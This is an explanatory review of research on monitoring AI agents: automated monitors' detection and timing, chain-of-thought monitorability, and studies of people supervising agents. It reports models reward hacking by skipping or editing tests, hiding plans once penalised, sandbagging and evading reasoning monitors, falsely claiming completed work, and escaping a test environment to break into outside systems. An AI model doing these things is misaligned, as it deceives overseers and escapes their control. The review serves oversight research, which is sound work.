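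The number of unsafe runs a monitor detects can be a poor measure of how well it works, as other monitors in the comparison show. Qwen3Guard, a general filter for harmful text, flagged 44% of unsafe runs but only 24% in time. ShieldAgent let only 5% of unsafe runs pass the last preventable step without an alarm, but it also flagged 65% of harmless runs. The larger version of StepSafe let 22% of unsafe runs pass and flagged 25% of harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for the task, did better than StepSafe on both measures, letting 18% of unsafe runs pass and flagging 17.5% of harmless ones.

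A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, placed the three points in each run, and a second model checked them. As further evidence for the labels, Gu and colleagues compared the share of unsafe runs each monitor caught in time with the share it caught at all, and the two were close for most monitors. This comparison would expose labels that place the last preventable step too early, because timely alarms would then count as late, but not labels that place it too late, because some late alarms would then count as timely.

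### Whether stopping would still have helped

The last preventable step is a judgement made by reading the run. *RESCUE* replaces that judgement with an experiment. The researchers tested two models that control a robot arm in a simulation, saving the simulation's complete state every eight or ten steps. From each saved point in a failed run, they restarted the robot between 4 and 16 times. In some restarts the robot continued as before, and in others it first made a fixed recovery movement, pausing, releasing any object it held and pulling back.

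The recoverability horizon is the last saved point from which one of the available responses still has a good enough chance of success. If Q(t, a) is the chance of success when the robot makes response a at step t, and the required chance is 50%, the horizon is:

H = the latest t for which the largest Q(t, a) is at least 0.5

In one failed run the horizon was step 48 of 220. By the next saved point, step 56, the estimated chance was below 50%.

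One of the two models failed 66 times on the main set of tasks. If the robot could only continue, 14 of those runs had a saved point with a 50% chance of success, and the horizon in those runs was typically at step 44. Adding the recovery movement raised the count from 14 to 34. In the other 32 runs, an alarm at any saved point would have been too late for either response, although the robot could still have restarted the task. In a test with a deliberately weakened controller, however, the recovery movement reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 to 41 out of 87.

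The time left to act therefore depends on both the agent and the available response. In the mail-order example, cutting the connection to the database saves records only during the six minutes of deletion, but the company can restore deleted records for as long as the backup exists. The company could measure this by rerunning the agent on a copy of its database. It couldn't do the same for emails that real customers had already received.

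Among failed runs that had both an alarm and a horizon, every real monitor raised most of its alarms after the horizon when the robot could only continue. However, the horizon often came so early that, for one of the two models, alarms at random times were also late in about 73% of recoverable runs. A monitor's delay therefore means little unless it is compared with the delay of random alarms.

### How run length inflated the scores

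All 262 failed runs in *RESCUE* ended because the robot ran out of time at step 220, while successful runs usually finished much earlier. A monitor could therefore recognise failures by waiting. The researchers demonstrated this with a score that only counted the steps so far, which achieved an AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

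One monitor measures how long it has been since the robot's hand last moved by more than a centimetre. Its AUROC was 0.979 over complete runs, but fell to 0.637 when the researchers limited it to the early part of each run, because most of its apparent performance had come from the length of the runs.

Good detection scores were also a poor guide to whether acting on the alarms was worthwhile. The researchers tested 15 combinations of monitor and test conditions on five measures of detection and timing, and the monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests. But stopping and restarting the robot was not reliably better than never stopping it in any of the 15 combinations.

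The reason is the work lost to false alarms. For the monitor of hand movements, the limit of about 1% mentioned earlier comes from comparing that loss with the work saved by catching failures. A detected failure saved 87 steps on average, equal to about 0.09 of a restart under the weights the researchers chose. The monitor detected 88% of failures, so it saved about 0.079 of a restart per failure. Stopping a run that would have succeeded wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts, including the work of the new attempt. There were 0.159 failures for every success, so the monitor would break even if it stopped 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or 1.0%, of successful runs. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at once would have broken even with false alarms on only 2.0–3.3% of successful runs.

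This calculation counts time saved as the only benefit of stopping, so it fits an agent that wastes effort better than one that does damage. An alarm that prevents the deletion of 300 customer records is worth far more than 87 steps of a robot's time, so a company can accept many more false alarms.

*RESCUE* also offers a rare comparison of internal and external monitors. One monitor read the internal activity of the robot's control model, while others used only the arm's movements or the commands sent to it. The internal monitor was good at ranking runs by risk, but its alarm threshold worked badly on new tasks, where the false-alarm rate was 26.5% instead of the 5% the researchers had set it for. Acting on its alarms led to an extra 0.50 restarts per completed task, compared with 0.08 for the monitor of hand movements. With weakened controllers, which failed more often, the internal monitor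 did save money in three of six tests.

### Predicting failure from the pattern of actions

A monitor can also look for signs that a software agent is going to fail. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces an agent's past runs to a map of which kind of action follows which, such as a search followed by an edit. Each kind of action is one state on the map, and 25 states are enough for SWE-agent, a program that tries to fix software faults. The monitor follows a new run on the map and raises an alarm based on how much the agent repeats itself and how many different states it has visited.

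On SWE-agent this monitor had a recall of 95.5% and a precision of 85.9%, and its alarms came on average 32% of the way through the run. These figures seem excellent until one considers that 84.3% of the runs failed anyway. Applied to 1,000 runs, they imply the following:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed runs | 805 | 38 | 843 |
| Successful runs | 132 | 25 | 157 |
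| Total | 937 | 63 | 1,000 |

Lift usually means a monitor's precision divided by the share of all runs that fail. Here it is 85.9/84.3, or 1.02, so a flagged run is only 2% more likely to fail than a run picked at random. Because 84.3% of runs fail, even a perfect monitor would reach a lift of only 1.19. The false-alarm rate shows the problem more clearly, since the monitor flags 132 of 157 successful runs, or 84%. If a company stopped every flagged run, it would save a lot of computing but lose most of the successful repairs.

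Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run would score slightly higher than the monitor on F1, which combines precision and recall (0.914 against 0.904). They point instead to the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of runs that fail. The AUROC was 0.66 around the time of the alarm, so the pattern of actions does contain some early information about failure. It rose to about 0.73 halfway through the run and 0.77 at the end. For complete runs, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.66 and the features of the map gave 0.79, so length explains only part of the result.

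The alarm at 32% of the run can't be compared with StepShield's early rate, because nobody has labelled where these runs went wrong. The agent may have made its decisive mistake 5% or 60% of the way through. Failure in these runs also means that the repair didn't work, which is usually harmless.

### Limiting false interventions by betting

The last two monitors raise false alarms, and their designers could measure the rate only afterwards. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to limit that rate in advance. Their monitor combines simple yes-or-no checks into rules. For example, a rule might fire when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool reports an error. One such event proves little, since successful agents also make mistakes, so the monitor collects evidence over many steps.

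It does this like a gambler who bets at every step that the rule will fire. The evidence starts at 1. If X is 1 when the rule fires and 0 when it doesn't, each step multiplies the evidence by:

exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(λ))

Here p₀ is a reference rate for how often the rule fires when no intervention is needed, and λ sets the size of the bet. The monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 1/α, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that a company might set at 0.1.

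Suppose p₀ is 20% and exp(λ) is 4. The denominator is 0.8 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6, so the evidence is multiplied by 2.5 when the rule fires and by 0.625 when it doesn't. With α at 10%, the monitor intervenes when the evidence reaches 10.

| Step | Rule fires? | Evidence |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Yes | 2.5 |
| 2 | No | 1.6 |
| 3 | Yes | 3.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 9.8 |
| 5 | Yes | 24.4 |

The monitor would intervene at step 5. In a run where the rule fires at random 20% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. A gambler making fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by ten, so the chance of a false intervention in such a run is at most 10%, however long the run lasts.

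Real runs are less regular, and the company has to learn both the rule and its normal rate from past runs. Chen and colleagues therefore require only that the rule's average rate stay low in most runs that need no intervention. They derive limits on false and missed interventions that also account for how much the learned rule would change if one past run were different. The company can use the same runs to learn the rule and to set the threshold. The main assumption is that new runs resemble old ones of the same kind. A new model, a new type of task or an attacker could make this assumption false, and the limits would then no longer hold.

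In a test on software repairs with Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, the monitor reduced the text the agent read and wrote by 34%. It wrongly stopped 13.6% of the runs that needed no intervention. The share of correct results rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. If this share refers to the runs that the monitor allowed to finish, the figures imply that it stopped only about 30% of the failing runs. It interrupted successful work much less often than the monitor for SWE-agent, but the two tests used different agents.

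A strict limit on false interventions also makes the monitor slower to intervene. With the numbers in the example, it takes at least three firings for the evidence to reach 10. If the company lowers α to 1%, the evidence has to reach 100, which takes at least six firings. That delay is acceptable for an agent that repeats a failing command for fifty steps, but not for one about to email a customer list to a stranger.

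Each time the rule fires, it can multiply the evidence by at most 1/p₀, which is five in the example. If α is 1%, the monitor can intervene after one firing only if its rule fires on fewer than 1% of harmless steps.

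## Experiments on reading an agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. It can contain a plan several steps before the agent carries it out. In the mail-order example, the faulty rule appeared in the chain of thought two steps before the deletions began.

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's written reasoning as a new opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave. It warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may not last, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

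Often only a model's developer can read the full text of its reasoning. OpenAI restricts access because unrestricted reasoning may contain material that breaks its rules on what users may see, and it suggests showing users a version cleaned up by a second model. Even summaries of the reasoning may be unavailable. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

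The text can also leave out what determined an answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an Anthropic study that gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Zaman and Srivastava have since objected that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so these figures may understate how faithful the reasoning is.

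### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) watched OpenAI's most advanced model of the time while it was still in training. The model received a reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it learned to pass without doing the work, either by ending the program before all the tests had run or by making the testing software skip them.

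GPT-4o, a weaker model, served as the monitor. One version read the agent's tool calls and outputs, and the other also read its reasoning.

| Monitor reads | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision, both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The drop in precision probably means little. The researchers identified true cases by searching for the code of these two tricks, so an alarm about any other kind of cheating counted as false. For the same reason, the recall figures cover only these two tricks, which the staff already knew and could find with a text search.

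The monitor ran during training, so the experiment also provides a little evidence on timing. The staff and the monitor noticed the early exit at the same time. The monitor found the skipped tests first, but Baker and colleagues think the staff would probably have found them soon after. This comparison shows how soon anyone noticed a behavior that was spreading through training, not how many steps into a run the monitor flagged it.

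### Penalising "bad thoughts"

If a monitor can find plans to cheat, a developer might use it to train the model not to make them. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model on coding tasks where it could edit the tests but was told not to. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The monitor in this experiment read only the model's reasoning.

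Without a penalty, the model cheated more as training went on, and the monitor's recall approached 100% because the model wrote its plans openly. The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the monitor raised an alarm. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that the model then cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the remaining cheating. In its reasoning during one run, the model considered several possible causes of a fault, then edited the test so that it checked nothing.

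A monitor with access to the actions could still have caught that edit. But the penalty had removed the warning that came before it, so a company relying on the reasoning would have lost that warning without any sign of the change. A small amount of this training improved the model without teaching it to hide its plans. Because it is hard to tell when hiding begins, OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning, even if that means accepting a somewhat less capable or more expensive model.

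### Three kinds of test

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a broader set of tests, which they presented again at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will do harm. The reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of the model's internal workings, provided that it contains enough for this prediction. Their 13 evaluations are of three kinds:

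- Intervention tests change one thing in the task, for example by adding a hint that a professor favours answer D. The monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the solution, such as a mathematical problem that requires one of two theorems. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of these routes.
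- Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect it.

The score for a monitor is:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, a monitor with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms when misbehavior is rare.

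Intervention tests need a different definition of recall because a model may choose the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it picks this answer in 25 of 100 runs without the hint and in 85 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85, and Guan and colleagues count recall as perfect for any monitor that flags at least 60. In their example, the hint determines 80 of the answers and the other five are lucky guesses, so a monitor could miss 20 of the 80 and still have perfect recall under this definition.

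### More reasoning, more evidence

Monitors that read only the reasoning scored much better than monitors that read only the actions and final answers. Monitors that read everything generally did best. Scores also rose with the length of the reasoning, so OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) suggests that a company could run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The company would give up a little capability and pay for more computing, but its monitor would have more to read. Asking the model follow-up questions after a run, and having the monitor read its reasoning about them, also raised scores.

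Monitoring the reasoning is less reliable where misbehaviour needs no planning. In one set of tasks, the tools didn't work, and the model could simply claim to have finished. In some real cases, it did so and its reasoning contained no sign of the lie.

Guan and colleagues also followed two of OpenAI's large training runs. Average scores rose early on and then held fairly steady, except for a notable dip in the middle of one run. They concluded that training by reward did not meaningfully reduce monitorability at that scale, but stressed that they had only two runs.

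To check that the tests could detect a real decline, researchers rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score dropped sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, and later its reasoning sometimes consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". When they penalised another model for mentioning three specific topics, only one of the 13 tests showed a decline, so a company that used just a few could easily have missed it.

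### Doubts about the scores

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that intervention tests try to determine whether a particular answer would have been different without the intervention, which researchers generally can't observe. Guan and colleagues accept this, so they score against a minimum. The result is a rough measure for a group of runs, not for any single run.

These tests also have to exclude questions on which the intervention had no positive effect. A hint may change one model's answers but not another's, so two models can be scored on different questions. Where the effect is small, chance can distort the score, and Guan and colleagues found one evaluation in which this had probably happened. OpenAI has since changed the procedure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer applies the released tests, describes the new method, which uses one set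 of responses to select the questions and a separate set to calculate the score. This prevents the same chance results from affecting both the selection and the score, but models may still be scored on different questions.

The other two kinds of test also have problems. A process test has no reliable negative cases, since a model can choose the right theorem and then make an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues therefore set the false-alarm rate to zero, so a monitor that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. They guard against this with handwritten counterexamples. In the impossible coding tasks, a model that found a legitimate solution would be wrongly labelled a cheat.

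It is also unclear how far the results of a test about hints apply to theft or sabotage. OpenAI replies that well-behaved models will commit few real violations for researchers to study, so harmless tests may have to stand in for them. It concedes that nobody yet knows how well such tests predict real failures. All the monitors in the 2025 study were also OpenAI models, and they may have understood the reasoning of related models more easily.

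### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 position paper. That paper asked developers to report this kind of change, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

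On the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that read everything also generally did worse on Astra. Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in two evaluations. In one of them, a patient's own opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, while the written reasoning looked like an independent medical argument.

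Monitors that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but part of this improvement is misleading. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitors did better on Astra because it hid the leak less skilfully.

Two further measurements suggest why the reasoning has become less useful:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of mathematical problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
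| Share of medium-length reasoning that followed an instruction about its form or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first row means that Astra can do much more without writing anything a monitor could read, although AISI cautions that the model may have seen some of the problems in training. The second row concerns the model's control over its written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI judged this control unlikely to be a major risk yet, partly because it decreased with further training. In Astra, however, it increased during training, and OpenAI had not established why.

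OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave to test its monitors. In one test, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack until the researchers told Astra that such a monitor existed. Astra then wrote much less, though it hadn't been told to hide anything, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that also read the actions still caught them all. In a set of sabotage tasks, monitors with access to the actions did far better than those that read only the reasoning. The 2025 tests usually found the reverse.

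Actions are much less informative when an agent deliberately does a task badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and avoid detection, a monitor of its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one set of questions, compared with nearly all for Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which reads whole runs, caught almost none for either model. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect this behaviour if Astra tried to hide it.

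These results come largely from tests in which Astra followed instructions to evade monitoring. In its other evaluations, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security rules. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When OpenAI gave Astra difficult mathematical problems to solve in secret, a monitor that read everything always detected the attempt.

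### Later measurements

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) revised the reassuring result about training. It found that training by reward and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better base models and some design changes also let models do more without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI now expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

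However, control and unwritten reasoning are only indirect measures of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relation between control and monitorability depended on the kind of instruction and the test. More direct evidence is consistent with OpenAI's forecast. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor is better at evading such monitoring in some tests. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening.

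One AISI result suggests that giving a monitor more text can make it miss more violations. In a simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. According to Exame, it missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose the number of records or the cause. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have led the monitor to overlook violations, or the two related models may share blind spots. This is a single result, but it gives a company good reason to test its monitor both with and without the reasoning before relying on either setup.

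### Earlier alarms or just more of them

The experiments show that reading the reasoning often helps a monitor detect more, but they provide much less evidence about whether it helps the monitor detect problems sooner. Neither recall nor g-mean² depends on the step at which the alarm comes. No published experiment appears to have tested the same monitor on the same runs, with and without the reasoning, and compared the steps at which it first raised an alarm.

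The 2025 figures imply some gain in time. The monitor's recall rose from 60% to 95% when it could read the reasoning, so a company would have received an alarm in about 35 more of every 100 cases. In the 60 or so cases that the monitor could catch without the reasoning, reading it may have brought the alarm forward by several steps or not at all.

The usefulness of an earlier alarm depends on where the plan appears. If the model writes it just before the tool call, only an automatic check is likely to be fast enough to use it. The monitor also has to recognise the plan as harmful. Most of these tests of misbehaviour look for signs of cheating or concealment, and the mail-order agent's reasoning contained neither. The agent wrote out its rule for finding duplicates at step 2, but a monitor looking for bad intent would probably have let it pass.

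OpenAI has reported how soon its monitoring system raised an alert for two incidents. In July 2026, its agents escaped from a test environment and later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded version of the system. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. OpenAI already knew about the attack when it ran this test, but the system detected the second incident live. In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Neither result isolates the effect of reading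 the model's reasoning, because the system also reads its internal activity and tool use. To find out how much time the reasoning saved, OpenAI would have to replay the same activity with the reasoning removed.

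## Studies of people supervising agents

An alarm from an automated monitor usually goes to a person, who has to work out whether the agent has done something wrong. Without a monitor, the person who set the task may be the only one checking the agent's work. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which will include some agents. Researchers have begun to measure how well people supervise agents, mostly in small studies of programmers and employees of technology companies.

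### Checks that cannot reveal the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had an obvious fault that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a hidden fault that the tests did not detect. Participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The researchers had told them that the supplied tests covered only basic functions.

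Participants corrected the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. To find out what went wrong in the others, Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person believes she has checked the work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- Behavioural oversight is what she visibly does to check it, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements or running an extra test.
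- Effective oversight is whether she finds the fault and corrects it.

These often disagreed. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the hidden fault in place. They had not simply skipped the checking either, as the number of tasks that reached each stage shows:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---:|
| The code had a hidden fault | 71 |
| The participant did more than run the supplied tests | 65 |
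| A check addressed a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| The participant recognised the fault | 30 |
| The participant corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected the other two faults without a targeted check.

In one task, the code should have added up a customer's charges and subtracted any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. Many participants never ran such a specific test. Some asked the agent to check its own code, so they were relying on the system that had made the mistake. In five tasks, participants produced the evidence but misread it.

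The manager at the mail-order company could easily do the same. She might search the cleaned customer table for duplicates, find none and feel sure that the agent had done its job. To discover that the agent had also deleted Andreas Keller's entry, she would have to look at the deleted records.

Confidence was a poor sign of a careful review. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one hidden fault and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time the repair took. They also spent more of the time not typing when they caught the fault (62%, compared with 43%), probably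 because they were reading or thinking. A company that counts keystrokes could therefore mistake its most careful reviewers for idle ones. Eye movements and heart rate were not reliable signs.

Participants got better with practice. They corrected 28% of hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the fault. An obvious fault may also make people look harder, though perhaps not for long. Participants corrected 12 of 24 hidden faults that came in the task right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence.

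The 39% detection rate is specific to this study. Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the agent's code was faulty in four of the six tasks. People at work may catch fewer faults than these participants did, because someone whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to look closely. They may also catch more, because real work matters to them. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

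### What the supervisor sees

A better display might help people check the right things. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tested several displays in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, in which an agent operates a web browser while the user can watch, edit its plan and approve its actions.

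The first study used the system's existing display, which lists every step the agent took, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to find how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had not found the price for a child and had estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Participants called the record long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to after missing a point.

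For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays of finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
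|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own questions, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked sensible. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how the agent carried out each one.

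In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trajectory and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the reported averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
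| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants recognised as many wrong answers with the new display as with the old one. The two additional correct verdicts were both on answers that were right. With so few participants, the 41-second saving could be due to chance, and the evidence that confidence rose is only slightly stronger.

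The extra confidence may be due to how the researchers filled in the specification. They marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, so false claims also received a green tick. Any summary based only on the agent's record repeats the agent's mistakes in a form that is quicker to read and easier to believe.

The list of assumptions looks more promising, although the study did not test it separately. Participants in the second study praised it, and two of them used it to find errors. For the mail-order agent, the list would include the assumption that people with the same surname, initial and address are one person. A manager who knows that relatives often live together could reject that assumption in seconds.

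### Watching while the agent works

All these participants checked the agent's work after it had finished, or could wait until it had. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who watched an agent work. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate a website's users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator working, and could pause a recording, let it continue, or skip it if they disagreed with an action.

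Participants avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when they worked alone and 85% when they supervised an agent, averaged over the 16 sites. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 sites, but their table shows a higher rate on ten, no change on four where everyone had already avoided the manipulation, and a lower rate on two. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Ending the task counted as a success, so part of the improvement came from unfinished tasks.

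The comparison also doesn't show how much the human supervisors contributed, because it doesn't include the agent working alone. In an earlier test without supervisors, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 of the 16 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervisors later did worst on those five sites, as did people working alone, so Operator was handing over the decisions people found hardest. On one of the five, which gave the false impression that users had to register, only 25% of supervisors avoided the manipulation.

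Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. When asked, participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative in 66% of cases when they supervised and 59% when they worked alone. Several saw only the product the agent had chosen, not the alternatives. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two, often missing actions while doing so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which distracted them from the website.

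In everyday work, people may hardly watch at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at least weekly. They identified four forms of oversight:

- In *a priori control*, the developer sets limits before the task, for example with a list of things the agent may never delete.
- In *co-planning*, the developer and the agent draft a plan together and divide the work into small parts.
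- In *real-time monitoring*, the developer follows the agent's actions or reasoning during the run and steps in if necessary.
- In *post hoc review*, the developer examines and tests the finished work.

The developers rarely watched agents as they worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that giving agents small tasks made this unnecessary, because the agents finish quickly and developers can look at the result instead. Some developers also found intervening unrewarding, because an agent did not get back on track after a correction and they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. When developers suspected trouble during a run, it was often because the run was taking unusually long.

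The developers relied mostly on reviewing the finished work, but many skimmed the changes or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. *Looks Fine to Me* shows the danger of relying on tests, since the supplied tests in that experiment missed every hidden fault. Some developers trusted the agent most in the areas they knew least, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

The interviews show how these people believe they work but do not measure how many errors they miss. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they may not reflect the longer tasks people have given agents since.

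### Approvals and interruptions in daily use

Companies that run agents can observe far larger numbers of people. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's programming interface. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. According to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article summarising the findings, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

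These experienced users also interrupted the agent more. jc-aiwiki, an online summary of the same report, gives an interruption rate of 5% for people with about ten sessions and about 9% for experienced users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* notes that experienced users interrupted more often during complex tasks. They may have replaced one kind of supervision with another, since a person who has switched off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step and has to interrupt it instead.

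A turn, the agent's work between one user message and the next, is usually short enough for a developer to watch. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch closely for that long.

A laboratory study of an hour or two could not have found most of this, because it is too short to follow a habit over 750 sessions and its participants have no real customers or deadlines. In a laboratory, however, researchers can plant an error and see who catches it. Usage records show that someone pressed "approve", but not whether that person had read the request or should have refused it. Resilient Cyber mentions that users approved 93% of requests. That rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if only one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve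 99%.

The change with experience also has several possible explanations. Some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start and needed time to find the setting. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who give up after ten, since they may be better programmers or have simpler work.

### How repeated requests may wear out attention

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Nearly all requests are harmless, so a person usually gains nothing by reading one carefully. She learns to read less, and approving becomes a habit. When a harmful request comes, it looks like all the others. She can approve 800 actions in 40 minutes if she spends three seconds on each, but that is too little time to read a script.

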